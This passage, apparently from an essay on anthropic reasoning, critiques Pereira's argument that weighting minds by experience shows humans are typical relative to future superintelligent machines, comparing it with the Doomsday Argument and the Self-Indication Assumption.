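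More fundamentally, nobody knows how to measure the amount of experience in a mind, or whether such a quantity exists. Pereira weights minds by experience because this makes humans typical among animals, then uses the weighting to infer that humans are also typical compared with future machines. Restricting the reference class to beings who don't know whether superintelligence will ever exist removes this result, because superintelligent machines would know and so be excluded. The argument also has the same form as the Doomsday Argument, and SIA cancels it in the same way.

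Pereira's principle also leads him to expect, contrary to Squark's account, that human-level intelligence is fairly common on planets with animals. If it almost never evolved on such planets, human minds would make up only a tiny part of all conscious experience. If he is right, evolution did not need extreme luck to get from animals to us.
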